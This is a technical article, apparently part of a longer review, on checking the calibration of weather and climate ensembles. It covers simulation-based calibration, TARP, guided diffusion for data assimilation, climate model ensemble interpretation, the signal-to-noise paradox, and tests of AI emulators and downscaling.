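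Much of the gain for heat came from fewer false alarms. At the record threshold two days ahead, about 99% of FGN's improvement came from cases in which no record was set. For records beaten by more than two standard deviations of the yearly extremes, the AI models' advantage grew to between 55% and 62%, but only 28 such cases occurred, and some may belong to the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble predicted these events about eight times as often as they happened in ERA5. Wessel and colleagues found instead that records happened about 1.5 times as often as the same ensemble predicted. The two studies used different references, grids and definitions of a record, any of which could help explain the disagreement.

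## How is a posterior checked when the truth is never seen?

Evaluators can check a temperature forecast against thermometer readings within days, but they can never directly observe some other quantities that ensembles describe. No network of instruments measures temperature and wind at every point of the globe at once, so the true state that a data assimilation system estimates is unknown. The true values of a model's uncertain parameters, such as the rate at which its clouds turn into rain, are also unknown. Evaluators therefore test posterior samples of these quantities on synthetic cases in which they know the truth, or against real observations that they held back.

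### Simulation-based calibration

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows that checking a posterior against a single invented case can mislead. Suppose a hidden quantity θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument reads y, which is θ plus an independent error with the same distribution. The prior and the reading are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the reading, at y/2, and the posterior variance is 1/2.

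Suppose the truth is 0 and the reading is 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and its 80% interval, from 0.14 to 1.96, misses the truth. If a programmer enters both variances as 10 by mistake, the mean is still 1.05, but the standard deviation is 2.24. The 80% interval then includes the truth, so the faulty program looks better in this one case.

Simulation-based calibration uses many cases:

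1. Draw a truth from the prior.
2. Simulate the observations that this truth would produce, including their errors.
3. Give only the observations to the method under test, and let it draw L posterior samples.
4. Count how many samples are below the truth. This rank is a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and check that all L + 1 ranks are equally common.

The test works because drawing a truth and then an observation produces the same pairs, in the long run, as drawing an observation and then a truth from the correct posterior for that observation. If the samples come from the correct posterior, the truth is therefore one more draw from it and is exchangeable with them. The rank histogram is read as it is for forecasts, so a U shape means the posterior is too narrow.

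Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 cases per bar. When computer time allows, they recommend 1,023 samples per case, because the 1,024 possible ranks can then be grouped evenly into fewer bars. The samples must also be independent. Many algorithms produce each sample by changing the previous one slightly, so the samples cluster, and the outer bars rise even when the posterior is correct. The usual remedy is to keep only some of the samples, for example every tenth one.

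### Flat ranks from a method that ignores the data

A method that returns the prior every time, whatever the observation, also passes this test. In the example, the truth and the samples would then both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Correct posterior | Prior returned every time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of the samples | y/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| Rank histogram | Flat | Flat |
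| Coverage of the 90% interval | 90% | 90% |
| Spread-skill ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Mean CRPS | 0.399 | 0.564 |
| Truth closer to the reading than a random sample is | 50% of cases | 70% of cases |

Like the climatological forecaster, a method that returns the prior can pass the rank check, but its CRPS is worse than that of the correct posterior. Both checks are necessary, because the ranks can miss a lack of information and the CRPS responds weakly to errors in spread. The prior's CRPS is a useful reference for the second check. The correct posterior has a CRPS 29% lower than the prior's, and a method that does not improve on the prior has learned nothing from the observations.

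Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that rank tests can detect a method that returns the prior, if the evaluator ranks a quantity that depends on the data as well as on θ. Statisticians had long believed this was impossible. The paper recommends ranking by the likelihood, the probability of the observations given a value of θ. In the example, this means ranking by distance from the reading, as in the last row of the table. Splitting the cases by the sign of the reading also works. The truth is above the median of the prior samples 75% of the time when the reading is positive and 25% of the time when it is negative, and these errors cancel in the pooled histogram.

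Modrák and colleagues tried this on a problem with two unknowns and three data points. After a handful of simulations, the likelihood revealed a method that returned the prior, and after about 20 it revealed a method that ignored one of the three data points. When a method ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of all the data still showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. An assimilation system that accidentally drops one of many instruments presents the same difficulty, so it is worth checking each type of observation separately.

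### Testing the joint distribution

A correct posterior produces flat ranks for every variable, but flat ranks do not guarantee that the posterior is correct. In another experiment, Modrák and colleagues drew two correlated unknowns independently, each from its correct marginal distribution. The ranks of each unknown were flat, but those of their sum, difference and product were not. The problem appeared soonest in the ranks of the likelihood.

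Choosing a revealing combination is harder for a map with a million values. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), which reduces each map to its distance from a random reference map. For each simulated case, the evaluator picks a reference map and computes the share of posterior samples that are closer to it than the truth is. If the posterior is correct, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Evaluators usually plot the fraction of cases whose share falls below each level from 0 to 1, and this curve should follow the diagonal.

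Distance can reveal a joint fault, as in the example of the two towns whose temperatures correlate at 0.9. If the samples treat the towns as independent, and the evaluator measures distance from the centre of the distribution, the truth ranks among the nearest tenth in 19% of cases and the farthest tenth in 12%. The correlated truths lie near a diagonal line, so they fall close to the centre, and also very far from it, more often than independent pairs do.

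TARP needs only samples and distances, which makes it suitable for diffusion models, whose probability densities are expensive to compute. Lemos and colleagues prove that a posterior is correct if it passes for every rule that assigns reference points to observations. In practice, a test uses one rule and a finite number of cases. The rule must use the observations, because a method that returns the prior passes whenever the reference points are independent of the data. Lemos and colleagues demonstrate this with 500 simulated cases of 50 readings each, in which uniformly random reference points did not reveal the fault but points placed near the first reading did. In the one-variable example, placing the reference point exactly at the reading turns TARP into the likelihood check and gives the same 70%.

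Both tests are now fairly standard for AI methods that infer parameters from simulations. Amerio (2026) includes them in the software library *GenSBI*, and *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) compares samplers by the average gap between the TARP curve and the diagonal. The tests need the least computation for networks that learn to produce a posterior for any new observation, because testing each additional simulated case takes almost none.

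### Why guided diffusion models are only approximate

Several AI systems for data assimilation work differently. A diffusion model learns to generate realistic weather without seeing any observations. When observations arrive, the sampler steers each step of the generation towards states that fit them. The same trained model can then use any mix of instruments. By Bayes' rule, the direction of each step has two parts:

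∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Here xₜ is a weather state that still contains some of the starting noise, y is the observations, and ∇ denotes the direction in which the probability rises fastest. The trained network supplies the first part. The second part depends on the probability of the observations given xₜ, which is an average over all the clean states that xₜ could become. The network supplies only the mean of those clean states.

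A common shortcut, diffusion posterior sampling, treats this mean as if it were certain. Rozet and Louppe (2023) explain in *Score-based Data Assimilation* that the shortcut is exact only when the remaining uncertainty about the clean state is negligible. Early in the process in the one-variable example, the clean value still has its full prior variance of 1, so the reading should have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 around its predicted value. The shortcut uses only the instrument error variance of 1, which makes the steering twice as strong as it should be. Solving the equations for infinitely small steps gives the following result.

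| | Correct posterior | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50y | 0.63y |
| Variance | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 90% | 86% |
| Variance of all samples pooled over cases | 1.00 | 1.23 |

The samples follow the observations too closely and have too little spread. The error is easiest to see in the pooled variance, because samples from a correct posterior, pooled over all cases, must reproduce the prior, whose variance is 1.

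Rozet and Louppe reduce the error by adding a term to the observation variance that shrinks as the noise disappears. They have to choose the term's size, and they use a single constant. *Generative Data Assimilation of Sparse Weather Station Observations at Kilometer Scales* (2024) makes the same choice for weather stations. Rozet and Louppe also add correction steps, which move the sample around at a fixed noise level so that errors do not build up from one level to the next. Appa, a global system by Andry, Rozet and colleagues (2025), instead estimates how uncertain the clean state is at each step. This approach would be exact in the example, where every distribution is normal, but it is an approximation in the real atmosphere, partly because Appa works on compressed weather states and has to linearize the network that expands them.

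Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026) explain in *Predict-Project-Renoise* that the steering becomes unstable when observations have no error, and that moving each sample to the nearest state that fits them instead gives the wrong distribution. Suppose one of the two towns is known to be exactly 2 degrees above normal. The other should then average 1.8 degrees above normal, with a standard deviation of 0.44 degrees. Resetting only the first town in a finished sample leaves the second with an average of 0 degrees above normal and a standard deviation of 1 degree. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe make the correction through the network, so that it also changes related places, then add noise back and repeat. Some bias remains unless the observations leave only one plausible state.

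### Twin experiments

The twin experiment is data assimilation's counterpart to simulation-based calibration. The evaluator takes a model run as the truth, computes what the instruments would have measured, adds random errors, and gives the assimilation system only these artificial observations. The evaluator can then compare the posterior with the model run at every point and time.

A twin experiment meets the conditions of a rank test only if the truth comes from the same prior that the system uses. In a system that runs continuously, that prior is the latest forecast, not climatology. Cases from one long run are also not independent, because an error on Monday affects the estimate for Tuesday. Developers often report only the error and the CRPS, which cannot show whether the spread is right.

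For small systems, a stronger check is to compare a method's samples with a close approximation of the exact posterior. Rozet and Louppe did this for a diffusion model on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system of three variables that stands in for atmospheric convection. They observed one variable, either every eighth step with small errors or every step with larger ones, and generated 64 sets of observations for each arrangement. Their reference was a particle filter with 65,536 simulations, a classical method that approaches the exact posterior as the number of simulations grows. They compared 1,024 trajectories from each method on how well they obeyed the equations, how well they fitted the observations, and how far apart the two sets were. The diffusion samples came close to the reference once the network's input included at least three time steps on either side and the sampler used at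 least two correction steps per noise level.

Particle filters cannot handle large systems. For a turbulent fluid on a 64 × 64 grid, Rozet and Louppe relied mainly on visual comparison and said that no reliable assessment tools existed at that scale. In one useful physical check, they sampled a trajectory that ended in an unlikely pattern of rotation, then ran the fluid equations forward from its first state. The result was almost identical to the sampled trajectory, so the sample was physically possible, but this does not show that the samples had the right probabilities. They could also have used rank tests and TARP, which need only simulated truths.

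Lemos and colleagues applied TARP to diffusion samples of a 256-pixel galaxy image, reconstructed from a distorted, noisy picture. They chose a normal prior, which also allows exact sampling, and ran 500 simulated cases with 1,000 samples each. The exact samples followed the diagonal, but the diffusion samples were clearly biased.

Andry and colleagues tested Appa on 2019 weather from ERA5. They simulated station measurements with 1% errors at about 11,000 real sites, which cover roughly 1% of the grid, and satellite scans with 10% errors. Because the truth came from ERA5 instead of Appa's own output, the test also checks the distribution of weather that Appa learned. It is still easier than a test with real observations because the simulated errors were independent and normal, and the sampler was given their sizes.

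The error of the mean and the CRPS both improved as the observations covered a longer period, up to about 24 hours, and then levelled off, while the spread kept shrinking. Andry and colleagues interpret this as a sign that earlier observations still inform the estimate. But information that narrows a correct posterior should also reduce its error. When only the spread falls, the spread-skill ratio falls too, which improves calibration if the ensemble was too wide and worsens it otherwise.

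Appa also provides a real example of samples that drift back to the prior. When it generates a whole forecast at once from a known starting state, its error and CRPS after about 48 hours are no better than those of random weather. Such samples could still have flat rank histograms. The same network does much better when it generates the forecast in six-hour steps, so the problem comes from the sampling, not from what the network learned.

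Computing time may explain why systems of this size rarely go through a full calibration test. Appa takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor to sample 25 hours of weather from observations. At that rate, 500 cases with 20 samples each would take 12,500 hours of processor time.

### When the simulator is wrong

Simulated tests check the computation but not the assumptions behind it. If the simulator misrepresents the instruments or the weather, the method learns the same mistake and still passes. In the one-variable example, suppose the instrument's error has a variance of 4, while the simulator and the method both assume 1. The method passes every simulated test, but on real data the squared error of the posterior mean averages 1.25 instead of 0.5, and the 90% interval contains the truth only 70% of the time.

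*Learning the cosmic-ray background of Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes with normalizing flows* (Eckner, Calore and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem in gamma-ray astronomy. The team trained a simulator of the background signal on 55 observing runs, and it matched five held-out runs to about 1%. But for the two objects they wanted to study, observed near the edge of the training conditions, the simulated background rate was off by 12% and 10%, so held-out data are useful only to the extent that they resemble the cases of interest. The team handled the error by estimating the rate together with the properties of each object. They warn that a wrong simulator can bias a posterior without any sign in the network's output.

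A posterior can be checked against real observations if the evaluator withholds them from the assimilation. In the example, the difference between the reading y and the posterior mean y/2 has a variance of only 0.5, because the assimilation has already moved the mean towards y. A reading from an independent instrument of the same quality would differ from the posterior mean with a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. An evaluator who checked the posterior against y would therefore conclude that its spread was far too large.

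To check a posterior against withheld observations, the evaluator converts each sample into the quantity the instrument measures and allows for observation error, as when checking a forecast. The squared difference between a withheld observation and the mean of many samples should then average the posterior variance plus the observation-error variance. In the example of the misjudged instrument, withheld observations from an accurate instrument with an error variance of 1 would give an average of 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 instead of the expected 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which reveals the fault.

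Checking a posterior against withheld stations is a weak test when observation error dominates. Suppose the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and a station typically differs from the grid-cell average by 1 degree. The typical departure should then be 1.12 degrees. If the posterior mean's typical error is actually 0.7 degrees, the departure grows only to 1.22, and an observation error of 1.1 degrees instead of 1 would produce almost the same increase. Withheld stations should also be far enough from the assimilated ones that they do not share errors. Withholding stations removes information, so the posterior being checked is slightly wider than the one that uses all the data.

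### An overconfident analysis behind a calibrated forecast

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (August 2026) shows why the starting state needs its own test. It adds randomness to Aardvark Weather, an AI model that forecasts directly from raw observations without a separate assimilation system. An encoder network turns nine streams of observations into a global state, and a processor network moves that state forward one day at a time. Random noise in the encoder represents uncertainty about the observations, while dropout in the processor represents uncertainty about the forecast model. Running the processor seven times with dropout for each of seven encoder samples gives 49 ensemble members.

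| Time | Average spread-skill ratio against ERA5 |
|---|---|
| Analysis (start of the forecast) | 0.60 |
| Day 1 | 1.03 |
| Day 5 | 0.95 |
| Day 10 | 0.93 |

At analysis time, the ratio of spread to error ranges from 0.43 for 500 hPa height to 0.68 for the north–south wind at 10 m. In a large ensemble, a 90% interval covers about 68% of cases at a ratio of 0.60 and about 52% at 0.43. The small number of encoder samples cannot explain the shortfall, since even the largest correction for seven members would raise 0.60 only to 0.69. Errors in ERA5 are not a good explanation either, because the encoder was trained to match ERA5 and its spread should include them.

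The ratio recovers within a day because the processor adds spread. On day 1, the encoder accounts for only 13% of the variance. The processor was trained on the encoder's uncertain starting states, so its dropout can partly make up for the spread that the encoder lacks. In a control version, whose processor was trained on starting states without noise, the encoder's share on day 1 was 25%. A good ratio on day 1 is therefore not evidence that the starting states are samples from the right posterior. Using the analysis ensemble on its own, for example to decide where new instruments are needed, would give overconfident estimates.

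The developers also withheld whole streams of observations from the encoder to see whether its spread responds to lost information. Unlike in the previous section's check, they did not compare the samples with the withheld data. Removing the most influential stream, an infrared satellite sounder called IASI, raised the encoder's part of the variance by 66% to 84% over the first four days, and changed the processor's part by at most about 10%. Removing the weather balloons, the least influential stream, changed both by about 1% or less.

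The encoder's spread thus responds in the right direction, but a spread that is far too small can do that too. If losing the sounder, the most influential instrument, makes the forecasts noticeably less accurate, a calibrated ensemble has to widen to match. But the total variance changed by only −3% to +4% when the sounder was missing.

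## How are climate ensembles judged?

A climate simulation should reproduce long-run distributions, such as that of the hottest day of the year in Madrid. Evaluators cannot check it day by day, as they can a weather forecast, because its heatwaves and El Niño events fall in different years from the real ones. They have only one observed history to compare it with, which gives each place 30 annual maxima in 30 years and a single warming trend.

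### Comparing two distributions

The integrated quadratic distance is the part of the expected CRPS that measures how far the forecast is from the true distribution. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, recommend it for comparing a simulated distribution F with an observed one G:

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

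Here X and X′ are independent draws from the simulation, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the observations. Suppose a model's three annual maxima are 30, 32 and 34 degrees, and the observed maxima are 31, 32 and 36.

| Thresholds | Simulated share at or below | Observed share at or below | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 31 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.111 |
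| 31 to 32 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 to 34 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 34 to 36 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.222 |

The distance is 0.333 degrees, and the second form gives the same result, 2.333 − 0.889 − 1.111 = 0.333. If we issue the simulated distribution as the forecast for each of the three years, the mean CRPS is 1.444, which is 0.333 + 1.111. The 1.111 depends only on the observations, so the mean CRPS and the distance rank models in the same order.

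Other distances can favour the wrong model when the record is short. A common choice is the area between the two curves, or Wasserstein distance. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give an example in which the truth is uniform between 0 and 1 and there is one observation. The expected area is 1/3 for the true distribution but only 1/4 for a model that always produces 0.5, so the wrong model scores better. In their simulations, a model with too little variability still scored better than the true distribution with as many as 25 observations. The integrated quadratic distance is smallest on average for the true distribution, whatever the number of observations.

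One study ranked 15 climate models by how well they simulated the temperature on the hottest day of each year across Europe from 1961 to 1990, using one run per model and 154 grid boxes. It measured each model's distance from two reanalyses, ERA-40 and NCEP-1. Three models were about as close to the reanalyses as the reanalyses were to each other, which is the best result one could reasonably hope for. The test covers one variable at one place at a time, so it does not assess how well the models simulate heat striking several regions at once.

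Like the CRPS, the distance responds weakly to errors in variability. If the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree, a model with 20% too little variability has a distance of about 0.006 from it. Two 30-year samples from the same distribution are 0.038 apart on average, so a 30-year record at one place is too short to reveal this error. Even a perfect match for 1961 to 1990 does not show how much a model will warm.

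### Do models scatter around the truth?

Climate assessments use collections of models from many research centres, which run the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Nobody designed these collections as random samples, so researchers have disagreed about what their spread means. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, describe the two interpretations discussed at a 2010 expert meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The truth-centred interpretation treats each model as a draw from a distribution centred on the truth. The other treats the truth as statistically indistinguishable from the models, or exchangeable with them.

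Projections depend heavily on whether the models are assumed to be centred on the truth or exchangeable with it. Suppose 20 models estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If each model is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the truth has an 88% probability of lying between the 7th and 14th lowest estimates. If the truth is exchangeable with the models, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 gaps below, between and above their estimates, so the range from the lowest to the highest has about a 90% probability of containing it. *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble* (2010), a blog post in which Annan describes a paper written with Hargreaves, applies both arguments to the CMIP3 models. The truth-centred interval is 2.7 to 3.4 °C and the exchangeable one is 2.1 to 4.4 °C.

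The two readings also predict different errors for the average of all the models. The table gives that error relative to the typical error of a single model.

| Models averaged | Truth-centred | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 |

Under the truth-centred reading, modelling centres could make nearly perfect predictions just by building more models. In practice, observations usually lie some way from the ensemble mean, and adding models does not close the gap. Some researchers had concluded from this that the models were biased and the ensemble too narrow. Annan argues that they had started from the wrong reading, since an exchangeable ensemble shows the same gap even when nothing is wrong with it.

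Annan and Hargreaves then tested exchangeability with rank histograms of present-day temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure. There is only one observed climate, so they pooled grid points instead of dates. The histograms were slightly domed, which suggests too much spread. The departure from flatness was small but statistically significant. Later tests of 28 models from the next round, CMIP5, gave a similar dome, but it was not significant after allowing for how few independent values a global map contains. Ensembles made by varying the parameters of a single model were mostly too narrow.

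These are weak tests of a projection because modellers already knew the present climate when they built and tuned their models. Annan says that the results do not show that the predictions are good.

### Right spread for the wrong reason

Past warming is a closer test, because it shows how models respond to greenhouse gases. Van Oldenborgh, Doblas Reyes and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of regional climate model trends*, compared 37 CMIP5 models with observed trends from 1950 to 2011. When they expressed each local temperature trend as warming per degree of observed global warming, the rank histogram was flat. When they instead divided each model's local warming by that model's own global warming, which isolates the regional pattern, the observations fell outside the ensemble's range in far more places than expected by chance. For rainfall, the ensemble was overconfident by both measures.

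The spread in the models' global warming hid errors in their regional patterns. Suppose models differ by 20% in global warming and, independently, by 5% in how strongly one region warms relative to the globe. If the region warms 15% more than the models' average pattern implies, its observed trend is only 0.7 standard deviations from the mean local trend, because the combined spread is about 21%. Compared with the spread of the patterns alone, the difference is three standard deviations. In the Netherlands, 88% of models had a lower temperature trend than observed, and 94% had a lower trend relative to global warming. The models that matched the strong Dutch warming did so because they warmed strongly everywhere.

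Neighbouring grid points share the same weather, so van Oldenborgh and colleagues estimated how uneven a rank histogram could be by chance. They took one run from each model in turn, treated it as the observations, and computed its rank histogram against the ensemble. The 90% range of these histograms showed how far from flat the histogram for the real observations could be if the real climate resembled the models as closely as they resemble each other.

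### Each model in turn as the truth

The same idea can test methods that adjust a projection, for example by giving more weight to models that reproduce past warming.

1. Choose one model. Its simulated past stands in for the observations and its simulated future for the truth.
2. Apply the method to the other models, using only the stand-in observations.
3. Score the resulting distribution against the stand-in future with the CRPS, and score the unadjusted ensemble in the same way.
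4. Repeat with every model and compare the average scores.

The test provides a known outcome for a climate two or four degrees warmer, which the real world cannot. However, modelling centres share code, so the evaluator should leave out models closely related to the one treated as truth. Otherwise the method can score well just because the ensemble contains a near copy of that model.

The test cannot detect errors that all models share, because these errors affect the model used as the truth as well as the models that predict it. For example, suppose projected warming varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 °C and has a correlation of 0.6 with past warming. A method that uses past warming correctly reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 °C. If all models lack a process that will add 0.8 °C to the real warming but did not affect the past, the method's projections will be 0.8 °C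 too low on average, and the test will not detect this.

| Projection | CRPS, stand-in truths | Coverage of 90% interval | CRPS, real climate | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models weighted equally | 0.564 | 90% | 0.740 | 79% |
| Adjusted by past warming | 0.451 | 90% | 0.668 | 74% |

In the test, the adjusted projection has a 20% better CRPS than the unadjusted one and perfect coverage. In the real climate, its CRPS is only 10% better, and it is more overconfident than the unadjusted projection.

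Statisticians can model the shared error explicitly. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) uses a framework that Rougier and colleagues proposed in 2013. The framework represents each climate model as a common component plus its own deviation, and the true climate as a scaled version of the common component plus a separate discrepancy. In the example, a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C would widen the unadjusted intervals by 28%.

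The size of the discrepancy is hard to estimate because the models contain no information about it. According to *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017), Chandler suggested using the squared gap between the observed past climate and the models' consensus. This estimate uses a single value, and if the discrepancy is normally distributed, the observed gap will be less than an eighth of the true standard deviation one time in ten. The past gap also doesn't include errors that appear only in a warmer climate.

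### Short records and the signal-to-noise paradox

Forecasts for the coming weeks, seasons or years fall between weather forecasts and climate projections. Forecasters test them with hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with a current model. A winter forecast can be tested only once per year, so 30 years of hindcasts provide just 30 cases, too few to support many firm conclusions.

Many studies of climate ensemble forecasts report a signal-to-noise paradox, in which the ensemble mean predicts the real world better than it predicts the ensemble's own members. The usual measure is the ratio of predictable components, the correlation between the ensemble mean and the observations divided by the correlation between the ensemble mean and a single member. A reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1. The best-known cases involve the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a seesaw in pressure between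 Iceland and the subtropics that affects winter weather across Europe.

The signal-to-noise paradox is a form of miscalibration. Suppose observed winters have a variance of 1, of which 0.36 is predictable. A model reproduces the predictable signal at half its real strength, giving it a variance of 0.09, and adds noise with a variance of 0.91. With many members, the ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.6 with the observations but only 0.3 with a single member, a ratio of 2. The members' total variance is correct, but the spread-skill ratio is 1.12. Doubling the ensemble mean and reducing the noise variance to 0.64 makes the forecast reliable and lowers its expected CRPS by 7%.

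A small ensemble can hide the effect. Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, derives how much the original formula underestimates the ratio. In the example above, the formula would give 1.82 with 100 members, 1.42 with 25 and 0.99 with ten, so the problem would not be visible in a ten-member ensemble. Corrected estimates can give impossible values, such as a correlation above 1. Roberts advises reporting these values instead of clipping them, because they indicate that the sample is too small to resolve the signal.

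Short records can also create the paradox by chance. In *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, Roberts and Vitart (2024) simulated perfectly reliable 100-member forecasts of a weakly predictable quantity, with a true correlation of 0.2. The ratio exceeded 1.5 in 30% to 35% of samples with 30 cases and in about 5% of samples with 300.

They then examined NAO forecasts from one version of ECMWF's model in two sets of hindcasts, using estimates that do not depend on ensemble size.

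| Hindcasts | Members | Start dates | Ratio of predictable components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2020 | 100 | 80 | About 1.5 for the average of days 16 to 45 |
| 1959–2023 | 10 | 3,120 | About 1 at all lead times |

The simplest explanation for the high ratio in 2001–2020 is that it was largely luck, though predictability may also have differed between decades. The 95% interval for the ratio in the shorter set ran from about 1.1 to 1.9, which suggests a fault, but chance had clearly distorted the daily forecasts. At many lead times, they had combinations of correlation, spread and variance that are mathematically impossible in a very large sample. The longer set's coarser grid does not explain the difference between the sets, because 100-member forecasts on that grid for the same 80 dates gave nearly the same results as the finer ones.

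*A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) replaces the correlations with scores. It computes how well the ensemble would score relative to its own climatology if the outcomes came from the ensemble itself, and divides this by the same quantity for the recalibrated forecast. In the example above, the CRPS version is 0.954/0.8 = 1.19. A value above 1 indicates the paradox, as it does for the correlation ratio, but the two ratios are on different scales.

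Bröcker and Bach applied the correlation ratio and the CRPS ratio to 25-member ECMWF hindcasts of the winter NAO from 1981 to 2009. The correlation ratio was 1.29, but its 95% interval, from −0.07 to 2.20, is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. The CRPS ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.20. Bröcker and Bach take this as much clearer evidence that the real winters were about as predictable as the model's. The narrow interval is weaker evidence than it looks, because in their artificial data with a correlation ratio of 1.52, the CRPS ratio was only 1.17, which lies inside the interval. With those data, the two measures were about equally good at telling a normal case from a paradoxical one.

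### AI emulators and downscaling

An AI emulator learns to imitate a physics-based climate model using a fraction of the computation, so it can produce far more ensemble members. Those members can be compared with many runs of the physics-based model, not just the one observed history. *ArchesClimate* (2025) emulates decadal predictions from a model of the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace in France. It ranks each generated member among five withheld members of that model, covering 1969–1979 and 2010–2020.

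The emulator's member is ranked in place of the truth, so the histogram's shape has the opposite of its usual meaning. A U shape means that generated members often fall outside the physical model's range, so the emulator has too much spread. A rival AI emulator, diffESM, produced a clear U shape for temperature over land. *ArchesClimate*'s spread differed between versions, and its developers suspect that one of their training losses added too much unstructured noise. Five reference members give only six ranks, and the outer two should hold a third of the cases, so the test can detect large errors in spread but not errors in the tails.

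In 2026, *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* compared a generative diffusion model with WRF, a physics-based regional model, on two storms in Switzerland in June 2018 and June 2021. Both models refined ECMWF forecasts from a grid of about 15 km to 1 km, at lead times up to three weeks. The study scored them with the fair CRPS against radar and rain-gauge data. Both were better calibrated than the raw forecasts. WRF had the best probabilistic skill for the 2018 storm, while the diffusion model did better than WRF for the 2021 storm and was more consistent overall.

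Each storm provides only 48 hours of rainfall, or eight six-hour periods, which is very little evidence about calibration. The study also chose both storms because they were extreme, which favours methods that exaggerate heavy rain.

*RainAtlas* (Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, with about 210,000 pairs of coarse and fine rainfall maps for each of the United States, Europe and East Asia. The models refine ERA5 data from a 24 km grid to 2 km, and the scores include the CRPS of eight-member ensembles. Lemaire and colleagues trained models on one or two regions and tested them on the others, and found that performance on the new regions varied substantially with the training regions. The test set deliberately includes extra cases of heavy rain, so a fair calibration estimate has to weight each case by the inverse of its probability of selection.

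None of these tests covers a climate warmer than in recent years. The test data for *ArchesClimate* end in 2020, the Swiss storms date from 2018 and 2021, and the *RainAtlas* test year is 2022. Testing a model in an unfamiliar region is a partial substitute, since the relation between coarse weather and local rain also changes there, but a warmer Europe will not simply resemble today's East Asia. If a downscaling model is perfectly calibrated now, and warming raises the local rainfall that goes with a given coarse map by one standard deviation of the model's predictive distribution, its 90% intervals would cover only 74% of outcomes.

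Developers could test for this with climate simulations. They would train an emulator on runs with little or moderate warming, then use rank histograms and the integrated quadratic distance to compare its ensemble members with several withheld runs with strong warming. For downscaling, a high-resolution physics-based model could supply the fine maps. A pass would show that the AI model had learned how the simulated climate responds to warming. If the physics-based model gets that response wrong, the AI model would reproduce the error and still pass.
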